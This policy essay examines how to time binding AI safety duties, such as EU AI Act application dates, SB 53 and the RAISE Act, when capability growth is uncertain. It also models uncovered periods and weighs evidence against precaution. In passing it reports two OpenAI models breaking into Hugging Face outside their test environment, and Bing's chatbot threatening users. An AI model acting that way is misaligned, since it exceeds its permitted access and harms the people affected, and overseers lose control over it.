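# Phasing in binding AI safety duties when capability timelines are uncertain

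## AI safety duties now in law and the pace of capabilities

AI safety laws require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to take steps such as testing a model before release or reporting a serious incident. Most of these laws take effect in stages, with requirements beginning on different dates months or years after adoption, so that regulators can hire staff and firms can prepare. Environmental and banking law has worked this way for decades. Staging is particularly difficult for AI because model capabilities change quickly and nobody can predict how quickly they will change next, so a requirement may begin after the danger it was written for has arrived.

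A *duty* is a legally binding requirement on an AI developer or user, so a company's public promise does not count. The *application date* is the day from which firms must obey a duty, and it is often later than the day the law enters into force. A *grace period* is a time after the application date when authorities do not yet enforce the duty, or existing products need not yet comply. The *uncovered period* is the time when a dangerous capability exists but the duty meant for it does not yet apply.

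*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and some laws define it by training compute. A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. In EU law, whether software is a *high-risk system* depends on what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams, or acts as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. A frontier model that writes poetry is therefore not high-risk, though a crude model inside a hiring tool can be. Much of the confusion about the recent EU delay comes from overlooking that the label depends on purpose.

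### The EU timetable

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most elaborate schedule of the laws described here. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed several of its dates. The schedule is now as follows.

| Application date | What starts | Date in the 2024 text |
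|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy"), eight banned practices | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; machine-readable marking of AI output from new systems | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new ban) |
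| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output from systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 |

The two big postponements, of 16 and 12 months, both concern high-risk systems and were made because technical standards and national authorities were late, according to the regulation's preamble. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for the safety of frontier models, were not postponed. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more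 than 10^25 operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

For the first year, though, the Commission had no power to enforce any of this. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

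By July 2026, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for eleven months, but the EU could not yet enforce them. That month, as 高 recounts, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

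The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the end of the main milestones at 2 August 2028, but some deadlines fall later. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley mistakenly lists this as a postponement from 2026, but the 2024 text already had the 2030 date. AI components of certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The same site still shows August 2027 for AI inside regulated products, a date that the Omnibus has replaced. Deadlines are best checked in the amended regulation.

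Sources also give different dates for when the Omnibus became law, because they refer to different steps. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 16 June. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, which Cooley treats as the date of adoption. The presidents of the two bodies signed the act on 8 July, the date in its official title and in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entry. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took legal effect when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. Until then, a firm that sold hiring software in the EU still formally faced a deadline of 2 August.

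The Omnibus changed the substance of the Act as well as its dates. It added the ban on "nudifier" applications, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also softened a duty already in force. Firms no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only to take measures that support this understanding. Finally, it moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime and into the EU's separate machinery rules, where equivalent requirements are due by August 2028.

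### US states, Washington and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

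Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the EU's high-risk rules, since it concerns software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature first set a start date of 1 February 2026. In August 2025 it moved the date to 30 June 2026, largely to give itself another session to rewrite the law, so the original duties may not have begun that day.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated output and safeguards for high-impact uses. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so Korean firms have had duties without penalties in 2026, much as providers of general-purpose models did in the EU a year earlier.

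The federal dispute has been over whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that takes action by Congress or a court. The White House also has an Accord with the leading AI companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the Accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Nothing in that description makes the commitment a binding duty. Because the federal government is contesting state laws and legislatures are still revising them, a drafter who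 relies on any of these American dates should check the current text of the statute.

### Measurements of capability

AI capability has no single measure, and the available measures disagree about the speed of progress. The easiest to understand is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

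The same results give about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the apparent pace depends a good deal on which model one takes as the frontier. The index measures paid office work, so it is only indirect evidence about the abilities that safety duties usually address, such as breaking into computer systems.

A more technical measure became public on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) from what came before. The loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th token that actually occurs, then over N tokens

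loss = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures.

The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures two days later. OpenAI had measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity used to drop about 2% a year and now drops about 14%.

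The steep line covers only nine months, which limits how far a schedule-writer can trust it. OpenAI concedes that the sample of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts Ord's explanation but allows that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers but disputes their meaning, and points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. On this reading, the company then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the jump is a catch-up that will end, and extending the steep line to 2028 would be a mistake. gw offers this as the default explanation without claiming to have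 proved it, and nine months of data cannot rule it out.

Loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Kaplan (2026) notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing Anthropic's own curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. An official who watched only the loss between 2023 and late 2025 would have seen almost no change, even though models learned to reason through long problems in that period.

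Broader indexes take in more abilities, but they depend on tests that models outgrow. The best known, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 150 that August, Gemini 3 Pro 153 in November, and GPT-5.4 Pro nearly 159 in March 2026. Epoch AI also looked for changes of pace across four metrics and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best.

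OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in early 2026 that appears in neither Epoch's index nor METR's own. METR discussed the mismatch in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. In an earlier METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

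### AI that speeds up AI research

The measurements matter more for a legal schedule if AI progress speeds up further progress, because past rates then understate future ones. The closest outside look at this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and AI use.

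METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, an estimate that Lorica rightly calls tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

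Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with newer entries, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the pace of OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited AI assistants for it then. Anthropic's doubling came a year later and may be the same one-time step. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, but less so to the estimate of the speed itself, which is what matters for setting legal deadlines. If it was a one-time step, though, the pace should now hold steady instead of rising again.

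In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Even with unusual access, METR could not say for certain whether they had.

Forecasts widen the range further. Many concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little human help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60%, which leaves 40% for later or never. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reckons that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, which from November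 2026 means before the end of 2027. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. People who work on AI or write about it for a living also have reasons to find it momentous, and neither forecast comes with a method that others could test. The forecasts are useful mainly for their spread, which runs from 2027 to well past 2028 and includes both of the EU's remaining high-risk dates.

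### Seven years and three months

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main provisions will not all apply until August 2028. Every model in OpenAI's loss record, from GPT-3.5 on, came out after the proposal. The wait was shorter for frontier models, whose duties applied a little over four years after the proposal and became enforceable after a little over five. For high-risk uses, the latest postponement alone lasts 16 months, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

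About twenty months remain until August 2028. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic held throughout, that period would contain roughly 38 months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The total would be 22 months at the low end of METR's range and 58 at the high end.

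## Estimating whether a duty will start in time

A drafter can judge whether a duty will start in time by comparing when it can realistically take effect with when the capability it addresses will arrive. Officials can roughly estimate the start date from experience with earlier laws. Nobody knows the arrival date, so the drafter has to use a range of possible dates and their probabilities.

### What makes up the lead time

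The *lead time* of a duty is the time between the decision to impose it and the point when regulators, testers and firms can carry it out. That time is needed to pass the law, write technical standards, equip testers and prepare firms.

Legislation can take the longest. The AI Act needed more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Delegating the details to an agency may not save time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rulemaking has become so complex and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. The article draws on schools of economics that distrust regulation, but this trend should also worry safety advocates. Guidance usually isn't binding, so a duty that a legislature delegates to an agency may never become binding either.

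Standards turn a general requirement, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can check. Late standards helped delay the EU's high-risk duties. They also delay the work that depends on them, since a firm cannot build to a standard before it is written.

Testers are scarce, and METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks. At that pace, one team would need more than two years to assess ten developers in turn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. A test that looked demanding when a bill was introduced may therefore be useless by the date the duty applies.

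The time firms need to prepare varies with the duty. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU had a year between the law's entry into force and their first duties. A shorter period may be enough where firms already do the work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that large developers have publicly promised risk assessments and staged releases. A law that requires these things should therefore not surprise them.

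Some of this work can overlap, so adding up the four durations overstates the total. Suppose a law takes 12 months to pass, its standards take another 12, firms need 6 months once the standards exist, and regulators can recruit testers in 9 months while the standards are being written. Then

lead time = 12 + max(12 + 6, 9) = 30 months.

Faster recruitment would not make the duty start sooner here, but each month saved on standards would bring it forward by a month. A short bill that only requires incident reports needs no technical standard. If it takes 9 months to pass and 3 to prepare for, the duty can start at month 12. These durations are invented, but the rest of the calculation uses the two start dates.

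### The expected uncovered period

Let T be the month in which the capability arrives and L the month in which the duty starts. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, under which the capability, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every month. With a median of m months,

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

The duty is late if T comes before L, and the uncovered period then lasts L − T months. Otherwise it is zero. Its expected length is

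E[uncovered] = L − (m / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/m)).

If the median m is 24 months, m / ln 2 is 34.6 months. A duty that starts at month 30 then has a 58% probability of being late, and the expected uncovered period is 30 − 34.6 × 0.58, or 9.9 months. Starting at month 12 lowers the probability to 29% and the expected period to 1.9 months. Both averages count on-time cases as zero. When the month-30 duty is late, it is late by 17 months on average.

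Each further month of delay adds P(T ≤ L) months to the expected uncovered period. That is 0.29 of a month for a duty starting at month 12 and 0.58 for one starting at month 30, so a delay adds more the later the duty is already set to start. If the month-30 duty slipped by 16 months, as the EU's rules for high-risk uses did, it would have a 74% chance of being late and the expected uncovered period would reach 20.5 months. If a drafter thinks such a slip is as likely as not, the expected period is about 15 months, compared with 9.9 if no slip is assumed.

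The assumption about arrival matters as much as the start date.

| Assumption about arrival | Start at month 30: chance of being late, expected uncovered period | Start at month 12: chance of being late, expected uncovered period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monthly chance, median 24 months | 58%, 9.9 months | 29%, 1.9 months |
| Constant monthly chance, median 12 months | 82%, 15.7 months | 50%, 3.3 months |
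| Rising monthly chance, median 24 months | 66%, 8.1 months | 16%, 0.7 months |
| 20% chance that the capability already exists, otherwise as in the top row | 66%, 13.9 months | 43%, 3.9 months |

"Arrival speeds up" can mean that AI progress as a whole is faster than the drafter assumed. If it is twice as fast, the median halves and both start dates look much worse. The phrase can also mean that progress starts slowly and accelerates, as it would if each generation of models helped to build the next. The third row models this second case with P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/24)²), which keeps the median at 24 months and makes early arrival less likely. A start at month 12 then looks fairly safe. A start at month 30 is late more often than under a constant chance, but by less time.

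The last row is easy to overlook, but a drafter should not assume that every capability is still to come. Even METR could not say whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Clustering doesn't change these averages, but it makes it more likely that several duties are late at once. Suppose three duties all start at month 12, each aimed at a different capability. If the capabilities arrive independently, the probability that all three duties are late is 2.5%. If a single advance in training produces all three capabilities together, it is 29%. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 is the sort of event that could produce several capabilities together. If that happened before month 12, a regulator would face three dangers in the same month with no duties in force, and would have enough staff to handle perhaps one of them.

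The median is the least reliable number in this estimate. Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. A large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s, and some laboratory leaders expected it within one to four years. People with similar training looking at the same data still disagree. A duty about hacking or biological weapons concerns a narrower ability, which may arrive well before any general milestone. The RAND team advises planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, without optimising around one date. For a single duty, that means running the formula with several medians and asking which start date would be tolerable under each.

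### The price of starting too early

So far the calculation counts only lateness, and it therefore always favours starting at once. A duty that begins before its danger exists also costs something, since firms and regulators do work that protects nobody yet. Let c_late be the cost of one uncovered month and c_early the cost of one month of premature compliance. The total expected cost is lowest at the start date for which

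P(T ≤ L) = c_early / (c_early + c_late).

Shops use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when they cannot predict demand. For the exponential case it gives

L = (m / ln 2) × ln(1 + c_early / c_late).

If a month without protection is as bad as a month of unnecessary compliance, the duty should start at the median, month 24. If it is ten times as bad, the duty should start a little after month 3. The formula also gives the weighting implied by a chosen start date. A legislature that deliberately chooses month 30 is acting as though a month of unnecessary compliance were 1.4 times as bad as a month without protection. That weighting is hard to defend for a duty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it may be reasonable for a costly duty aimed at a modest harm.

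The best start date for a duty is often earlier than the lead time allows. When it is, the useful question is how to shorten the lead time, and the overlap calculation above shows which kind of work to speed up.

### Waiting to learn

The cost rule treats the drafter's knowledge as fixed, but officials learn over time, which can be a reason to delay a decision they cannot undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about whether to develop or preserve natural land, and Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year.

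Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 20%. The horizon is two years, and everyone will know after the first year whether it is safe. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 in total if deployment is irreversible. Waiting a year and then deploying only if the technology is safe has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. So waiting is better, even though deploying now also has a positive expected value. If society could withdraw a harmful technology after the first year, deploying now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, and there would be no reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open in this way *option value*.

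Delaying a technology keeps open the option of avoiding its irreversible harms, but delaying a safety duty also keeps open the option of avoiding the duty's own irreversible effects, such as spending on a purpose-built testing laboratory or a small developer's permanent exit from the market. Robert Pindyck described this conflict in his work on the timing of environmental policy. The sunk costs that a policy imposes on firms are a reason to delay it, while the risk of irreparable damage is a reason to adopt it sooner. In theory, either reason can be stronger, depending on the size of the costs and the damage and on how much we would learn by waiting.

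For frontier AI, the harms look harder to reverse than the duties. Nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, but legislatures loosen or postpone AI duties quite readily, as the EU and Colorado have done. Companies cannot recover money already spent on compliance, though the law that required it can change within a year or two. This favours acting early on the gravest risks. The case is much weaker for a hiring tool whose errors a court can correct.

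### How fast a risky technology should spread

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a model of a whole economy, in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one with faster growth. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

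Let Q_O and Q_N be the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ the yearly rate at which it strikes if so, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ the damage in that sector as a multiple of its output. In the paper's numerical example, a sector should adopt the new technology only when

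Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance of being caught by a disaster multiplied by the discounted value of the lost output and the permanent damage. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the extra output exceeds the expected loss in more sectors. The best path therefore starts slowly and speeds up later.

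It finds that faster growth of the new technology can justify slower adoption when the potential damage is large. More powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. With an initial disaster probability of 20%, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

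Those durations should not go into any timetable. The 20% is a surveyed estimate of existential risk from AI, doubled to allow for lesser disasters, and the other parameters are also assumptions. Much of the difference between 40 and 60 years comes from how close the growth rate is to the 4% discount rate. Moving from 2.6% to 3.8% growth raises the factor 1 / (ρ − g_N) from 71 to 500. The result also reverses for sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on the modelling assumptions, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

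Two lessons do carry over to legal schedules. First, years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. With the paper's parameters, two such years lower the probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 18%, and twenty lower it to about 8%. Second, the model supports treating sectors differently. In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and a regulator can improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date while leaving the others free. The paper compares this with the EU's high-risk category, but under the AI Act firms may already sell most high-risk systems, and the duties start later.

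Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely the technology spreads. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people learn by waiting, as side effects come to light, and also by doing, since a larger deployment reveals things that a small one cannot. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up something harmful, while learning by waiting delays the gains. The firm deploying the technology may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore part of the harm to others or capture too much of the gain.

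Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up, and it moves the cap as evidence comes in. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap and faces an infinite penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator finds the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only public information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. In the model, a firm goes slower than the cap because it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open, and society gains from that caution too. Their earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), paired a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation.

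The paper also proves that, among policies with this worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that a regulator never has reason to abandon it halfway. This matters because legislatures cannot bind their successors and often move the dates they have set. To compute a cap, however, the regulator must be able to observe how far the technology has scaled and must put values on its benefits and harms. The paper gives no number for AI, and no law now in force caps the speed of scaling. Its result does give drafters a reason to let a limit change with the evidence.

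### When firms do not yet know how to comply

The lead times above assume that firms know how to meet the duty. For the most demanding duties, they may first have to do research to find out how. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this case. In the model, a regulator wants to promise both a *risk ceiling*, which caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and a *development deadline*, which caps how many months late any capability milestone may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

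The numerical example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

1. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. A hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet.
2. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At a constant rate, that means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. It is about 57 times the ceiling.
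3. Safety research has to cut the hazard by that factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. Getting under the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
5. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
6. If safety research were less productive than assumed, the 17.2 months would stretch in proportion. They exceed 30 once productivity falls below 17.2 / 30, or 0.57 of the assumed value.

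The minimum time is ln(h / c) / (a × s), where h is the final model's hazard, c is the ceiling, s is the fastest learning rate at the assumed productivity, and a is the true productivity as a fraction of the assumed one. Because the time depends on the logarithm of h / c, halving the ceiling adds only 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, but nearly 6 months if research is half as productive.

No rule can guarantee both promises if the regulator cannot rule out productivity below 0.57. Productivity above 0.57 does not guarantee them either, because a company that spends everything on safety research never builds the next model. Under a policy Gan constructs, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy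 keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all service for the first 30 months. The paper does not settle whether both promises can be kept when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

Most of these inputs are judgments. Gan takes five from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under a strict safety regime, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. Gan then sets safety research productivity at the level that makes the risk fall from 75% to 40%. The bound of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a number based on a guess about how well a hypothetical regime would work. Other inputs are illustrative, including computing power that doubles every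 six months and the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Gan says the magnitudes are not estimates. The results also weaken if safety knowledge goes out of date. If half of it is lost as capability rises, the policy of learning first needs higher productivity than Gan assumes.

The argument's structure is more useful than its numbers. A ceiling can be legally in force but impossible to meet, because the knowledge needed to comply also takes time to develop. Starting late makes this worse. At full speed, the example's hazard passes the ceiling after 13 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a ceiling that takes effect near the end would already have been exceeded.

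Gan also qualifies the common view that slower is safer, because delay helps only to the extent that someone uses it to make the models safer. Some danger comes from each step to a stronger model, and some from every month in which a dangerous model is running. Slowing down adds more of those months. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level.

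### Acting before the evidence is in

All of these models require probabilities and costs that officials rarely have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

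One response is to ask for strong evidence before imposing heavy duties. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue highly committal policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill. The argument for this view is that delaying a duty has option value, because a rule written around the wrong danger wastes money and may be hard to repeal. Governments can still act while they wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends policies that generate evidence, because the existing evidence is so limited.

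Casper and colleagues reply that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent that proof from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A clean record can mislead too, as nine successful flights did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. This last point is consistent with Acemoglu and Lensman's arithmetic, in which two years without incident barely change the odds.

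The paper's remedy relies on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. Thin evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen such measures, including frontier model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Critics object that these would burden developers, and the paper responds that the burden is much lighter than that of substantive rules. Critics also fear that the information would lead to stricter laws later. The paper responds that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is the purpose of having evidence.

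Casper and colleagues go a little far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible, since fifteen duties together cost more than one and burden small developers more. But the cost rule supports their main point. If a month of premature reporting is a tenth as bad as an uncovered month, the best start is around month 3, even with a median arrival two years away. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their strict standard for highly committal policy, and they too called for registration, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in it. California's SB 53, which requires published frameworks and incident reports, is largely a process law. The remaining dispute is over when to limit training or release. The evidence does not settle that question,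 and the answer depends on how bad and how permanent one thinks the harm would be.

Another challenge concerns the arrival date itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of their effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They and Bommasani now want serious reform of institutions and more investment in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails.

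If they are right, the uncovered period overstates the danger, because harm starts some time after the capability exists. If the lag is a year, a duty that starts at month 30 has the same exposure as one that starts at month 18 with no lag. The chance of being late drops from 58% to 41%, and the expected harmful gap drops from 9.9 months to 4.0. This large correction is probably fair for AI in hiring or medicine, since employers and hospitals take time to buy and install software.

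For harms that spread through ordinary use, a drafter can add a lag for adoption to the date a capability is expected to arrive. For theft, sabotage and loss of control, it is safer to assume no lag, because these dangers do not depend on institutions adopting the technology. No institution had to reorganise itself before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a criminal with a capable hacking tool can use it without going through institutional procurement. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line. They advise governments to time safety and security measures by what models can do and how far that changes existing risks, and to time help for displaced workers by what happens in the labour market.

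## Choosing which duties start first

A law on frontier AI usually contains several duties, and a new regulator can rarely handle them all at once. A drafter can decide their order by asking four questions about each.

1. How long does the duty take to prepare?
2. What does it cost if it proves premature?
3. Which later duty depends on what it reveals?
4. Can anyone undo the harm it addresses?

Under the cost rule described earlier, the ideal start date depends on the cost of starting too early and on how permanent the harm would be. Permanent harm makes each month without the duty more damaging, so the ideal date is earlier. Preparation time sets the earliest feasible date, and the duty starts on the later of the two dates.

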